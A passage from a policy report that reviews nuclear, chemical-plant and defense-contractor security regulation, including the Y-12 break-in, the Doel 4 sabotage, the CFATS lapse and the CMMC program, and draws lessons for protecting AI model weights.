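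The Union of Concerned Scientists objected most strongly to the new radiation test. In its *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026), Lyman argued that the test would accept an attack that caused a release worse than the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. The test's limit comes from existing safety rules, which use 25 rem for a person who spends two hours at the edge of the site. That is five times what a nuclear worker may normally receive in a year. A core can melt without exceeding that dose if the containment building holds, as it largely did at Three Mile Island. The NRC answers that existing reactors would comply by continuing to prevent core damage. But they could also choose the new test, so whether the NRC is right depends on how many do.

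Lyman also doubts that local police can replace a plant's own guards, because the police may be busy elsewhere and may lack the training and equipment to handle a terrorist attack. If they have a long drive to the plant, they could also arrive too late to stop the attackers. The rule would let a plant rely on police only if a site analysis showed that the plant could still meet the NRC's standard.

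The expected savings suggest that the NRC doesn't expect large plants to dismiss guards in large numbers. It estimates that the whole package, including changes to drug testing, would save between $561 million and $1.01 billion over 30 years, or roughly $50 million a year. That is about $1 million a year for each existing site, much less than the cost of even a minimum guard force. The modest saving also strengthens the critics' case, because the country would accept some additional risk of a nuclear disaster for slightly cheaper electricity.

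The union did welcome one provision, which would strengthen protection against theft of high-assay low-enriched uranium. Many small reactors now in development would use this fuel, which is more useful to someone building a bomb than ordinary reactor fuel.

Public comments on the proposed security rule closed on July 27. The rule was apparently still pending in late October, when a separate rule on reactor licensing became the first major change to reactor regulations completed under the executive order (gHale, 2026, *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d*). The proposal would give companies 180 days to comply after the NRC publishes the final version.

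The NRC bases several of the cuts, including those to drills, on the good record of existing plants. It asked the public whether companies opening new reactors, which have no such record, should get the same relief. AI developers would also start without a record, so they would struggle to argue for lighter tests before a regulator had run any.

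## Two nuclear security failures, at Y-12 and at Doel

The Y-12 National Security Complex in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, processes and stores uranium for American nuclear weapons. It had long been considered one of the most secure facilities in the country. Early on July 28, 2012, three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through its fences and defaced the building that holds its weapons-grade uranium. Two years later, someone drained the oil from a turbine at Doel, a nuclear power plant in Belgium, and the regulator suspected a worker.

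### A department that regulates itself

The NRC's rules for power plants don't apply to Y-12. The Department of Energy (DOE) owns the site, and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a semiautonomous agency within DOE, hires contractors to run it. DOE writes security orders that the contractors must follow under their contracts. GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2014) describes a system that otherwise resembles the NRC's: a classified policy specifies the attackers that the most sensitive sites must be able to defeat, and inspectors test the guards with mock attacks.

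The main difference is the regulator's independence. In *Statement of Hon. Daniel B. Poneman* (2013), the then deputy energy secretary called DOE a "self-regulated agency" that also owns and operates its sites. When its inspectors find an expensive problem, the department has to pay for the repair.

By 2009, DOE and NNSA officials had become worried about the cost of physical security. NNSA's budget for it had doubled from about $360 million in 2001 to $728 million in 2008. Some officials also thought that heavy oversight was slowing the sites' work. Over the next three years, NNSA replaced two sets of DOE security requirements with looser policies of its own. DOE's independent inspectors suspended their full inspections from 2010 until April 2012, and NNSA relied more on contractors to evaluate themselves.

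### Through four fences

The outermost fence at Y-12 had no sensors. The three inner fences around the uranium building did, and the activists set off alarms when they cut through. Poneman told the U.S. House of Representatives that guards should have arrived within a minute or two. The official timeline is classified, but the nun, Megan Rice, said guards first appeared 30 minutes after the group breached the first fence, according to the Center for Public Integrity. She may have been counting from the outermost fence, where nothing would have alerted the guards.

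The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012) reports that an officer inside the building checked the fence with a movable camera. NNSA procedures allowed this only if the camera was locked in position, because an intruder can see where a moving camera is pointing. The camera showed the activists, but the officer didn't notice them. Another officer silenced an alarm without looking outside. When the activists beat on the wall with a hammer, guards assumed they were a maintenance crew, since crews sometimes turned up in the dark without warning.

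The first officer to arrive stayed in his patrol car to answer a cell phone call. He noticed the activists only when they walked up to the car and "surrendered." He didn't draw his weapon, and he let them wander around and take things out of their backpacks until a supervisor arrived and took control.

### Alarms that nobody believed

Y-12 planned to spend about $150 million on security that year. Part of the trouble came from Argus, a recently installed alarm and access system that cost more than $50 million. According to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Security Improvements at the Y-12 National Security Complex* (2015), the project saved money by connecting Argus to the old sensors and wiring. Argus was more sensitive than the system it replaced, so false and nuisance alarms rose by nearly 25 percent. Staff had listed almost 200 problems before the switch, 36 of them critical to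 the system's operation, but managers put off fixing them until Argus was running.

Animals set off many of the alarms. Gregory Friedman, the inspector general, told the House that the guards had become numb to them.

Operators are supposed to use cameras to check whether a squirrel or an intruder set off an alarm. A fixed camera covering the spot where the activists got in had been broken for about six months. DOE's chief inspector, Glenn Podonsky, testified that one of two broken cameras took a day to repair and the other only needed a circuit breaker flipped. DOE required sites to start repairing critical equipment within 24 hours, but Y-12 had put its cameras in a lower category, and NNSA's policy set no deadline.

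Routine tests didn't reveal the full extent of the damage. Testers checked only that a device was sending a signal, and they missed a broken feature that would probably have detected the activists as soon as they entered the zone between the fences.

When equipment failed at Y-12, the site could send an officer to look instead. This is sensible for a day or two, but it could last for months. It also depended on the guards who had stopped trusting the alarms.

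Two companies shared responsibility for security at Y-12. B&W Y-12 ran the site and maintained the cameras and sensors, while WSI Oak Ridge supplied the guards under a separate contract. WSI belonged to the company formerly known as Wackenhut, whose guards had slept on duty at Peach Bottom. Guards at Y-12 often didn't learn that a camera was broken until they tried to use it.

Federal officials at Y-12 received a daily list of the broken equipment. They told the DOE Office of Inspector General that under the new approach to oversight, they couldn't make the contractor repair equipment while a substitute was in place. One official said superiors had told them not to evaluate how the contractors did their work.

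Budget decisions also weakened the site's security. NNSA dropped plans for an extra barrier around the uranium building before completing the building in 2008, although officials disagreed about whether cost was the reason. After NNSA told Y-12 to plan for a smaller security budget, the guard contractor ended nightly interior patrols.

### High marks before the break-in

NNSA's *Performance Evaluation Report for Babcock and Wilcox Y-12 Technical Services, LLC* for the year before the break-in found "an overall strong level of performance" in physical security. Much of the favorable information came from the contractors, whose self-assessments NNSA's local office used for its quarterly reports. Headquarters used those reports to give the site high ratings.

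Y-12 also did well in tests. In its evaluation for 2012, NNSA rated physical security "Unsatisfactory" because of the break-in, but noted that in that year's exercises the guards had been highly effective against the kinds of attackers described in DOE's threat policy. In May 2012, DOE's inspectors concluded that the alarm system was very likely to detect intruders.

The inspectors were right about the alarm system, because the sensors detected the activists. But their review didn't cover how people would respond to the alarms. A mock attack that guards know about in advance also can't show whether they would take an alarm seriously at 4:30 on a Saturday morning after months of false ones.

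Y-12 complicates the argument that regulators should rely on tests instead of paperwork, because better records could have exposed the problem much earlier. GAO found that the contractor's system for monitoring its own performance, which NNSA had certified, didn't track false alarm rates or security equipment maintenance until after the break-in. A regulator could ask AI developers for the same two measures, since a security team that gets too many false network alerts may also start ignoring alerts.

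Tests are more convincing when guards don't know what is coming. After the break-in, DOE added exercises with little or no notice. It also had to rewrite a test for Y-12's guards because an inspector found a copy in a guard company vehicle the day before officers were due to take it. Oak Ridge Today's *DOE inspector finds no evidence of cheating but questions testimony* (2012) reports that captains, lieutenants and other officers had received the test and its answers. Investigators found no evidence of an attempt to cheat, but they doubted the contractors' testimony that nobody had intended to. An earlier investigation, in 2004, found that two Y-12 guards had seen computer simulations of the scenarios for a performance test.

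Inspectors also have to return to see whether repairs last. Podonsky told the House that a full inspection in 2008 had found serious problems at Y-12. The site took corrective measures in 2009, but Podonsky believed they deteriorated over the next two years. He thought the break-in might not have happened if the site had fully corrected the problems and kept them from returning. Y-12 didn't get another full inspection until after the activists broke in.

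### Who paid for the failure

WSI lost its contract (Associated Press, *Security company fired after nuke plant break-in*). B&W Y-12 took over the guards but lost $12.2 million in fees (Huotari, 2013, *Security breach costs B&W Y-12 $12.2 million*). That is almost 190 times the fine the NRC proposed over the sleeping guards at Peach Bottom. NNSA could withhold so much because it was the company's customer. B&W Y-12 still earned $35.9 million of a possible $60.9 million that year.

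NNSA then chose a group led by Bechtel to run the site. According to ENR, the break-in was a factor in the decision but not the deciding one, and Bechtel had been part of the previous management team.

The site's plant manager and chief operating officer retired 12 days after the break-in, and six contractor executives responsible for security lost their positions. DOE reassigned NNSA's security chief while it investigated. When a congressman asked at the September 2012 hearing whether anyone had been fired, Poneman pointed to people who had retired or been moved out of their jobs.

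Y-12 stopped operations for two weeks, but its alarm problems lasted much longer. Between May 2012 and July 2014, an average of more than 35 percent of the alarms that operators handled each month were false or nuisance alarms. The site had connected its new security system, Argus, to old sensors to save money, but a review for the site estimated that it would need about $300 million to meet its security needs and finish Argus properly. NNSA officials said the true cost was unknown.

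NNSA began restoring the DOE orders it had replaced. It also reorganized its headquarters security office twice, and GAO found that the second reorganization essentially reversed the first.

The activists took no uranium and never got inside the building. Poneman said many more layers of protection stood between the outermost fence and the material. Guards might also have reacted differently to people who looked dangerous. Friedman said some officers had testified that they might have shot the activists if they'd had a clear view of them. A later DOE review found that other sites with the most sensitive nuclear material were adequately protected against a terrorist attack. The break-in is therefore poor evidence that thieves could have left Y-12 with uranium. But the guards wasted the time that the fences and alarms were supposed to give them to stop an attack.

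### One open valve at Doel

On August 5, 2014, Doel 4, a reactor of about 1,000 megawatts in northern Belgium, shut down automatically. Its steam turbine had lost some 65,000 liters of lubricating oil in 37 minutes, according to VRT NWS's *Enquiry into Doel 4 sabotage centres on terrorism*. The oil had drained through a valve that workers can open in a fire to move the oil quickly into an emergency tank. Someone had opened the valve by hand without an order.

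A turbine's shaft spins on a thin film of oil, without which the metal parts can grind together. The worst damage was in the turbine's high-pressure section. Power Engineering's *Electrabel confirms Doel 4 nuclear power plant sabotage* (2014) reported that the outage could cost Electrabel, the plant's owner, €40 million a month. Repairs would cost an estimated €30 million. In December, The Brussels Times' *The AFCN imposes stricter security measures for Belgian nuclear power stations* reported that Electrabel would restart the reactor on December 21, four and a half months after the shutdown. By those estimates, the outage and repairs would have cost about €210 million in total. Belgium was also struggling to generate enough electricity at the time.

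Nuclear Engineering International reported that the Belgian nuclear regulator had concluded the leak "probably resulted from a voluntary manual intervention." World Nuclear News' *Doel 4 shuts down after worker action* (2014) said regulators thought a worker had probably caused the leak deliberately. Electrabel, which filed a criminal complaint, said no outsiders had entered the plant but declined to say whether an employee could have caused the leak on purpose.

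André Vandoren, a Belgian official, thought the culprit had prepared the act for a long time and said investigators were focusing on terrorism. The investigation ended after seven years without identifying the culprit, so the motive is unknown. A grudge against the company would explain the known facts at least as well as terrorism.

### People who are allowed inside

If the regulator was right, fences and guards could not have prevented the sabotage, because the culprit already had permission to be there. Background checks can keep out an applicant with a violent record or a false identity, but they are much less useful against someone who has given no sign of trouble, or who becomes angry or radicalized after years on the job. They are still worth doing, since they probably reduce the number of dangerous employees, but a plant also has to limit what one trusted person can do alone.

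The regulator responded by imposing stricter safety and security measures on all of Belgium's nuclear power plants. A rule requiring two people in sensitive areas would be an obvious defense against this kind of sabotage, because the culprit would need an accomplice or have to act in front of a witness. Good access records and cameras would help investigators afterward and might also deter an employee who expected to be caught.

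The valve is difficult to secure because workers may need to open it quickly in a fire, and a lock could slow them down. A breakable seal and an alarm would let them open it immediately while alerting the control room, but the alarm would help only if someone responded before the oil drained out.

The sabotage damaged the non-nuclear part of the plant, and no nuclear material was stolen. The reactor shut down as designed. But someone who wanted to hurt Electrabel or reduce Belgium's power supply didn't need to get near the nuclear fuel. Likewise, an employee or contractor who can reach a training cluster's cooling pumps may be able to stop a run without access to the model weights.

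## The chemical plant security program that lapsed

From 2007 to 2023, the federal government regulated security at thousands of privately owned sites that held dangerous chemicals. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ran the program, the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS). DHS took more than five years to approve the first security plan, but it had cleared most of its backlog long before Congress let the program expire.

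### From an inventory to an approved plan

Congress ordered the rules in 2006 because terrorists could release toxic chemicals near a city or steal them to make weapons. DHS listed 322 chemicals and set a threshold quantity for each. The rules applied to universities, food processors and warehouses as well as chemical manufacturers. But the law exempted public water systems, among others, so the program could cover a tank of chlorine at a factory but not at a water treatment plant.

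Suppose a plant stored 40 pounds of hydrogen cyanide, which a thief could use as a weapon. The threshold for that chemical was 15 pounds, according to *Critical Infrastructure Protection*, a GAO director's testimony to Congress (Caldwell, 2012). The plant therefore had to report its location and its holdings of listed chemicals in an online survey called the "Top-Screen." DHS used a computer model to decide whether the plant was high risk. If it was, DHS provisionally placed it in one of four tiers, with the most dangerous plants in Tier 1.

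The plant then sent DHS an assessment of its own weaknesses, and DHS assigned it a final tier. The plant wrote a site security plan for meeting 18 standards, in areas such as perimeter security, access control, background checks and cybersecurity. The standards were performance-based, so the plant could use, say, a guard or an alarmed steel cage, as long as DHS agreed that the result was good enough. An inspector visited before DHS approved the plan, and inspectors were supposed to return every two years to check that the plant was following it. If it wasn't, DHS could order corrections. The law also allowed fines and, as a last resort, an order to shut down.

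GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2013) counted the plants that had a final tier in January 2013:

| Tier | Plants | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (highest risk) | 117 | 3.4% |
| 2 | 406 | 11.6% |
| 3 | 1,040 | 29.8% |
| 4 | 1,932 | 55.3% |

About 90 percent of these plants were in the program because someone could steal a chemical and use it elsewhere. CFATS is therefore a closer precedent for protecting model weights from theft than the grid standards are. Coverage depended mainly on what a site held, so even a small laboratory could be covered. An AI rule could likewise apply to any site, large or small, where a developer keeps a copy of the weights.

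Writing vulnerability assessments reduced the danger before DHS had approved a single security plan. Officials told GAO that the work had prompted more than 1,600 sites to get rid of their listed chemicals, which also freed those sites from the rules. Some of the chemicals may have ended up at other sites, but there were still fewer places to guard. AI developers could also reduce the number of places to guard by deleting spare copies of their model weights.

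### A leaked memo and a backlog of years

In November 2011, the new director of the DHS division that ran CFATS sent her superiors a memo about its problems. Someone leaked it to the press a month later. More than five years after Congress passed the law, the division had not approved any site security plans or carried out any compliance inspections. At a U.S. House of Representatives hearing in March 2012, the chairman said the plants had submitted 4,200 plans.

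DHS devoted about $442 million to the program from 2007 through 2012, so money wasn't the main problem. But it had hired people without the right skills, had no adequate training program for inspectors, and hadn't told reviewers how to judge a plan. Without guidance, reviewers treated the 18 standards as a checklist, although Congress had wanted plants to choose their own measures. Under an interim process that began in late 2011, specialists took turns reading each plan, and then a single quality reviewer had to check thousands of plans.

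Performance-based standards made the shortage of skilled staff worse. Deciding whether an unusual combination of locks, cameras and guards is good enough takes experience, and DHS had to make that decision thousands of times.

The memo was largely one manager's view. Her superior told Congress that it wasn't a formal audit and left out significant progress, and another official thought its tone was too negative. But the senior officials GAO interviewed generally agreed with the parts they had seen.

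In July 2012, DHS began having teams of specialists review each plan together. It approved 18 plans by the end of the year. GAO calculated that at the expected rate of 30 to 40 a month, DHS would need another seven to nine years to review the roughly 3,120 plans it hadn't started. The estimate left out about 900 plants still waiting for a final tier.

DHS had also put plants in the wrong tiers. In 2011, it corrected bad data in its model and lowered the tier of about 250 plants, about 100 of which then left the program. The model also treated every plant as equally vulnerable, however good its security, because DHS didn't trust the plants' self-reported information.

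The NRC took only 18 months to approve nuclear plants' new security plans, but it had far fewer sites and decades of experience regulating them. DHS had a new staff and began with surveys from about 40,000 sites. An AI regulator would have few companies to oversee, like the NRC, but its staff would be as new as DHS's was. It would also have to compete with AI developers for people who understand their systems. Congress should give the regulator time to hire and train reviewers before the companies' first plans are due.

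### The recovery

The backlog shrank much faster than GAO had predicted. By November 2013, DHS had approved 362 plans, about 8 percent of the total, according to the Congressional Research Service (2014). By April 2015, about 900 plans were left, and GAO expected DHS to finish them in 9 to 12 months, or 75 to 100 approvals a month. GAO had based its earlier estimate on 30 to 40 a month. DHS also added threat and vulnerability to its risk model and had experts review the new version, according to HSToday.

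The program still relied on plants to report their chemicals honestly. In April 2013, an explosion at a fertilizer company in West, Texas, killed 15 people. The company stored ammonium nitrate, a listed chemical, but had never sent DHS a Top-Screen. Other plants reported bad data. The Washington Times (2015) described one with more than 200,000 pounds of ammonia that gave its "distance of concern" as 0.9 miles, when investigators thought the true figure was at least 2.4. That year, GAO also found that DHS had no documented procedure for dealing with plants that broke their approved plans.

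CISA took over the program in 2018. By 2023, it covered about 3,200 of the country's roughly 45,000 chemical facilities, according to GAO's September 2026 review, *Chemical Security*. Chemical Facility Security News' *CFATS Lapse Impacts* (2023) quotes CISA's average of 160 inspections a month. That is about 1,900 a year, enough to visit every covered plant at least once every two years.

According to Dark Reading's *CISA to Congress*, CISA said the program had improved plants' security by around 60 percent, but it's hard to know what that means. The more useful figure is that CISA found gaps on about a third of its site visits. CISA officials gave GAO examples such as unmonitored alarms and missing background checks. Inspectors were evidently finding real problems, though nobody can say how many an attacker would have exploited.

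Robert Cramer, a GAO lawyer, reported in April 2007 that DHS expected the rule to cost $3.6 billion. That would be about $800,000 for each of the roughly 4,500 plants that DHS first considered high risk. This figure may be too high, because CISA's *Retrospective Analysis of the 2007 Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards* (2020) found that the original forecast overestimated the number of plants affected. The measures CISA priced were mostly ordinary, such as chain-link fences, steel doors, cameras and concrete barriers. By comparison, the smallest guard force the NRC allows at a nuclear plant would cost around $4.2 million a year.

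### How the program ended

Congress never made CFATS permanent. The 2006 law authorized the program for three years, and lawmakers kept extending it. In July 2023, the House voted 409–1 to extend it for another two years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023). Senator Rand Paul blocked an attempt to take up the bill in the Senate on July 26, shortly before the recess, and the program's legal authority expired two days later.

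According to CISA's *Industry Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) Resources*, after the program lapsed the agency could no longer require plants to report their chemicals, admit inspectors or follow their approved security plans. CISA still encouraged plants to maintain their security measures. But it began to lose track of which plants held dangerous chemicals, because a plant that started storing hydrogen cyanide the day after the lapse did not have to report it.

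The companies and trade groups GAO interviewed most missed the government's checks of workers and unescorted visitors against its terrorist watchlist, which CFATS had required plants to use. Companies can't search the watchlist themselves, though they can still buy physical security such as fences. The checks had cost CISA about $500,000 a year and covered about 500,000 people.

Those checks found 13 people on the watchlist, about one in every 39,000. CISA had been receiving about 9,000 names a month. In a November 2023 post, four months after the program lapsed, Kelly Murray, who ran CISA's chemical security work, estimated that the missed checks would probably have identified someone with terrorist ties by then (Murray, in *Resilience in a Time of Uncertainty*). Her estimate roughly matches the earlier rate, since four months of names comes to 36,000. At the same rate, CISA would have found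 about nine people between the lapse and December 2026. Being on the watchlist doesn't prove that someone is planning an attack, but it is a good reason to investigate before that person can enter a chemical store alone.

The program had not resumed by September 2026, when GAO urged CISA to offer the checks to plants that wanted them. DHS had already rejected the idea in August, citing legal, privacy and resource problems. CISA still offers advice and training through a voluntary program called ChemLock, but it has stopped most of the on-site assessments. Its active chemical security staff fell from 214 to 52 between September 2024 and September 2025. The administration's 2026 budget proposal, quoted in Chemical Facility Security News (2026), would have ended ChemLock too.

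It isn't clear how much security at the plants has suffered. CISA told GAO that it hadn't assessed the effects of the lapse, and it no longer keeps the old inspection data in a form that GAO could review. Company representatives said their trust in CISA had eroded as experienced staff left. They used to discuss weaknesses with their contacts there without fear of punishment, and some no longer knew whom to call. Congress could restore the legal authority quickly, but CISA would have to rebuild its staff and relationships, which took years the first time.

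The laws behind the grid and nuclear rules have no expiration date. An AI security law could have one, since the technology changes quickly and lawmakers should have to revisit rules that may no longer fit. Congress could also require a review every few years and leave the companies' duties in force if it missed the deadline. With an expiration date, a single senator could end the rules by blocking their renewal just before a recess, even if nearly the whole House supported them.

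### A break-in at the regulator

CISA still had the plants' files after it lost the power to enforce their security plans. In January 2024, six months after the lapse, a hacker broke into the Chemical Security Assessment Tool, the online system plants had used to submit those files. The hacker exploited flaws in Ivanti Connect Secure, a remote-access product. On January 19, CISA had ordered federal agencies to protect themselves against flaws in that product, and its director later wrote that CISA had "rapidly complied" with the order. The intrusion began four days after the order was issued.

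CISA (2024) told plants in a June letter that the hacker might have had access to their Top-Screens, vulnerability assessments, site security plans, user accounts and the personal data they had submitted for watchlist checks. With those files, an attacker could learn which chemicals a plant held, where it was weakest and what defenses it had. CISA added that the data was encrypted and that investigators had found no evidence that the hacker had copied any of it or moved beyond the Ivanti device.

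DHS had sounded less certain in an April notice to Congress, which Grassley (2025) attached to a letter demanding more answers from CISA. In the notice, DHS called the system "antiquated" and admitted that CISA could not "disprove access or exfiltration with a high degree of confidence." CISA had also found copies of the encryption keys inside the system, though it said the hacker couldn't have seen them. The investigation continued after April and may have settled some of these doubts. Still, finding no evidence of theft is less reassuring when investigators can't fully determine what happened inside the system.

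The files included personal data on 506,191 people. Most of the records contained little more than a name, date of birth and gender, and DHS rated the risk to these people as moderate. CISA couldn't contact them because it had never collected their addresses, so it asked the plants to notify them. The Record had revealed the incident in March, according to its article *CISA confirms hackers may have accessed data from chemical facilities*. CISA's letter to the plants is dated June 20, almost five months after the break-in.

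An AI regulator, whether CISA or another agency, would be an even more attractive target. A foreign intelligence service could learn from a frontier developer's security plan where the company keeps its model weights and which defenses it hasn't finished. The regulator would have to protect these plans about as well as the company protects the weights, or avoid holding them. Inspectors could read the most sensitive parts at the company's offices and take away only their conclusions. This would make it harder to compare companies or have several specialists review a plan, but a hacker who got into the regulator's network would find much less to steal.

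## Rules for companies that hold defense secrets

Grid rules mainly keep electricity flowing, and nuclear rules protect reactors and dangerous material. A fuel plant can weigh its uranium to find out whether any is missing, but a thief can copy model weights without removing the originals. Defense contractors have had to protect information from this kind of theft for decades. The US government requires companies to get a clearance before they can hold classified information. Companies with sensitive but unclassified information must meet a list of cybersecurity requirements, though for years the government mostly relied on them to report their own compliance.

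### Clearing a company and its staff

A facility clearance is an official decision that a company may hold classified information. According to the National Security Law Firm's *How Facility Security Clearance Actually Works*, a company needs a sponsor to get one, and the government grants clearances only where someone needs classified access.

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) then examines who owns the company and who can control its board, because a foreign investor with enough influence could gain access to the secrets. The rule in the eCFR requires the company to appoint US citizens as its security officer and as head of its insider-threat program. The government investigates both of them and the company's senior manager.

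Before an engineer at a cleared company can read a classified missile design, the government must clear the engineer too, and the engineer must need that particular design for the job. The engineer must read it in an approved room, on a computer system authorized by the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency. The *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual* (2020), which contains these rules, also requires cleared employees to report foreign travel and foreign contacts.

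DCSA oversees more than 12,500 cleared facilities, according to GAO's *Industrial Security* (2026). Defense Department guidance generally calls for a security review every 12 or 18 months. DCSA conducted about 4,600 reviews in fiscal year 2025, enough to visit each facility once every 2.7 years. HSToday, citing GAO, reported that this was less than 40 percent of the required inspections.

Some of these facilities keep no classified material on site, which makes the gap less alarming. DCSA set up a central office in 2019, partly to reduce its regional inspectors' workload. But people in all 12 of GAO's focus groups with DCSA staff said the office had too few employees.

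DCSA recorded 815 security violations in fiscal 2025. Nearly 60 percent were "data spills," in which classified information ended up on an unclassified system, according to ExecutiveGov. Attaching the wrong file to an email can cause a spill. A developer's staff could make a similar mistake by leaving a checkpoint on a server meant for test data.

The agency spent $163.2 million on this work that year, or about $13,000 per cleared facility. A regulator overseeing a few dozen frontier sites could inspect each one much more closely with the same total budget.

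### Submarine secrets on an unclassified network

Most military suppliers don't have a facility clearance. About 200,000 companies supply the Defense Department, according to GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026). Many hold "controlled unclassified information," such as technical drawings that the government restricts but hasn't classified. Since 2016, the department has required these companies to meet the 110 security requirements in SP 800-171, a National Institute of Standards and Technology document. The requirements cover areas such as multi-factor authentication, removable drives and the repair of known flaws. Companies agreed to them in their contracts, but the department had no process for checking compliance before it awarded the work.

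In January and February 2018, Chinese government hackers broke into a company that worked for the Naval Undersea Warfare Center and took 614 gigabytes of data, Nakashima and Sonne reported in *China hacked a Navy contractor* (Washington Post). The data included material on a secret project called Sea Dragon, as well as sensor data and the electronic warfare library of the Navy's submarine development unit. All of it was on the contractor's unclassified network, although officials said that, taken together, it could be considered classified. Stealing a frontier model's weights would require moving only a few times as much data.

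The hackers also took information about the codes submarines use to communicate. Fortune's *Chinese Hackers Steal Sensitive Data on U.S. Subs and Missiles* (2018) pointed out that the Navy might limit the damage by changing its codes. An AI developer whose weights are stolen has no similar remedy, because changing its own copy does not affect the stolen one.

After the Post's story, Defense Secretary Jim Mattis asked the department's inspector general to review contractors' cybersecurity. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information* (2019) found weaknesses at the nine contractors it assessed from its sample, including poor use of multi-factor authentication, weak passwords and known flaws that companies hadn't fixed. In a separate case, classified information remained unprotected on a commercial cloud service for almost two years.

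The audit's sample was small and wasn't random, so it can't be used to estimate how common these problems were. The department couldn't have known either, because it didn't track which contractors held the information. Inside Defense reported on another audit that found similar failures at contractors doing military research, whose work is closer to an AI developer's.

### The attempt to replace self-attestation

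The Department of Defense created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) in 2020 to check whether contractors met the requirements they had already agreed to. Companies complained about its complexity and cost, so the department simplified the program. It began adding CMMC to contracts on November 10, 2025, and planned to phase in the tougher checks over three years.

The cost estimates below come from the department's rulemaking. The Level 1 figures cover one year, and the Level 2 figures cover three.

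| Level | Requirements | Planned check | Small company | Larger company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: routine contract information | 15 | Self-assessment every year | $5,977 | $4,042 |
| 2: some controlled information | 110 | Self-assessment every three years | $37,196 | $48,827 |
| 2: defense-related controlled information | 110 | Outside assessor every three years | $104,670 | $117,768 |

The cost estimates leave out the security itself because companies were already supposed to have it. An outside assessment would cost a small company almost 90 percent as much as it would cost a larger one with far more revenue.

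Level 3, which covers the most critical unclassified information, adds 24 requirements to protect against advanced hackers, such as those working for states. Government assessors check compliance. The department estimated that a larger company would spend $21.1 million to implement the extra measures and another $4.1 million a year to maintain them. This is the program's closest estimate of the cost of resisting a foreign intelligence service, and it is small compared with the cost of a frontier data center. But it applies to ordinary company networks, and securing thousands of AI chips that constantly exchange data could cost much more.

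Few companies had a Level 2 certificate by the middle of 2026. Infonaligy's *Only 1,042 of 76,598 Companies Have CMMC Level 2 Certification*, a vendor's blog post, put the share at 1.4 percent about six months before outside assessments were due to become mandatory. Vendors benefit from alarm about the deadline, but assessors were scarce. GAO counted 92 authorized assessment firms in December 2025. Assessing all 76,598 companies every three years would require each firm to finish about 280 a year, more than one every working day.

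On July 13, 2026, the Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, suspended the move to outside assessments. Companies must still meet the 110 requirements, but they assess themselves, and the government checks only a selected few. Officials said the mandate would have driven many companies out of defense work. They put the cost to small businesses at more than $7 billion, according to SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026).

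SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reported that more than half of those who answered the department's request for comments supported the pause. This is unsurprising, since the responses came from contractors affected by the program. In *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it* (2026), Katie Arrington, a former chief information officer at the department, argued against loosening the standard. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported that a task force had outlined several short- and medium-term changes by late October.

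Some of the progress may have survived the pause. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* describes a survey in which most respondents had earned a Level 2 certificate or were still working toward one. But two other industry surveys, reported in Kovacs's *Contractors' CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind* (2026), found that contractors' ability to prove compliance hadn't kept up with their confidence. Companies with a product to sell published all three surveys.

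Much of the criticism of CMMC concerns small businesses, which make up about three-quarters of the defense industry. Those objections are weak against a rule that would cover only a handful of frontier developers.

Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, wants the program to rely less on assessments that describe a company at one point in time. This criticism applies to AI more directly, because a developer that rebuilds its training software every few months could pass one inspection and be running a very different system by the next.

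### Penalties that depend on a contract

A company that lies in its self-assessment can face a fraud case. Under the False Claims Act, someone who knowingly makes a false claim for federal money can owe three times the government's loss. An employee who reports the fraud can receive part of what the government recovers.

In March 2025, the Justice Department announced a $4.6 million settlement with MORSECORP, a Massachusetts defense contractor. The company had reported a security score of 104 on a scale from −203 to 110. A consultant later put the score at −142, and the company waited almost a year to correct the score it had reported. The case began with a whistleblower's lawsuit. That May, Raytheon and a company that had bought part of its business agreed to pay $8.4 million to settle claims of poor security on a network used for defense work.

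These settlements are larger than most penalties for weak security at power companies and nuclear plants. They also give a company's own security staff a reason to report problems, which matters when inspectors rarely visit. The law firm Jenner & Block's client note *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II* warns that the suspension leaves this legal risk in place and may increase it, since the government now depends on self-assessments.

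A contractor can also lose work. It needs the right CMMC level to win a Defense Department contract, and DCSA can revoke its facility clearance. Losing either could ruin a company that depends on military orders. A frontier developer that earns most of its money from other customers could give up the contract instead of complying.

Even a developer with military contracts could keep its main models outside the rules for both controlled unclassified information and facility clearances. The first category excludes information that a company holds on its own systems and neither received from the government nor created for it. Facility clearances protect classified information, and commercial model weights normally aren't classified. To cover the weights, Congress would have to apply the security duties to them directly.

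### What Edward Snowden's clearance didn't prevent

Edward Snowden had a top-secret clearance when he copied classified files from the National Security Agency (NSA) and gave some of them to journalists in 2013. He worked for a contractor, Booz Allen Hamilton, at an NSA site in Hawaii. He had also worked as a systems administrator, a job that can give people access to far more files than they need to read.

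The House intelligence committee said Edward Snowden had removed about 1.5 million documents. Officials had trouble establishing what he had taken, partly because he took copies and left the originals in place.

Clearance investigators look for warning signs such as debts, crimes and suspicious foreign ties. Snowden said he acted to expose mass surveillance, a motive these checks are unlikely to predict. Like the suspected saboteur at Doel, he had authorized access. Clearances may still keep out many spies, but it's hard to count the people they deter from applying.

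Facility inspections at Booz Allen would have done little to prevent Edward Snowden's leak, because the files were on the NSA's network. After the leak, the NSA's director announced that systems administrators would need a second person's approval to copy certain data. The same safeguard would suit exports of model weights.

### Whether to vet AI researchers

Some people want military-style clearances at AI companies. In the 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, called for strict vetting, clearances and constant monitoring of staff at the leading laboratories.

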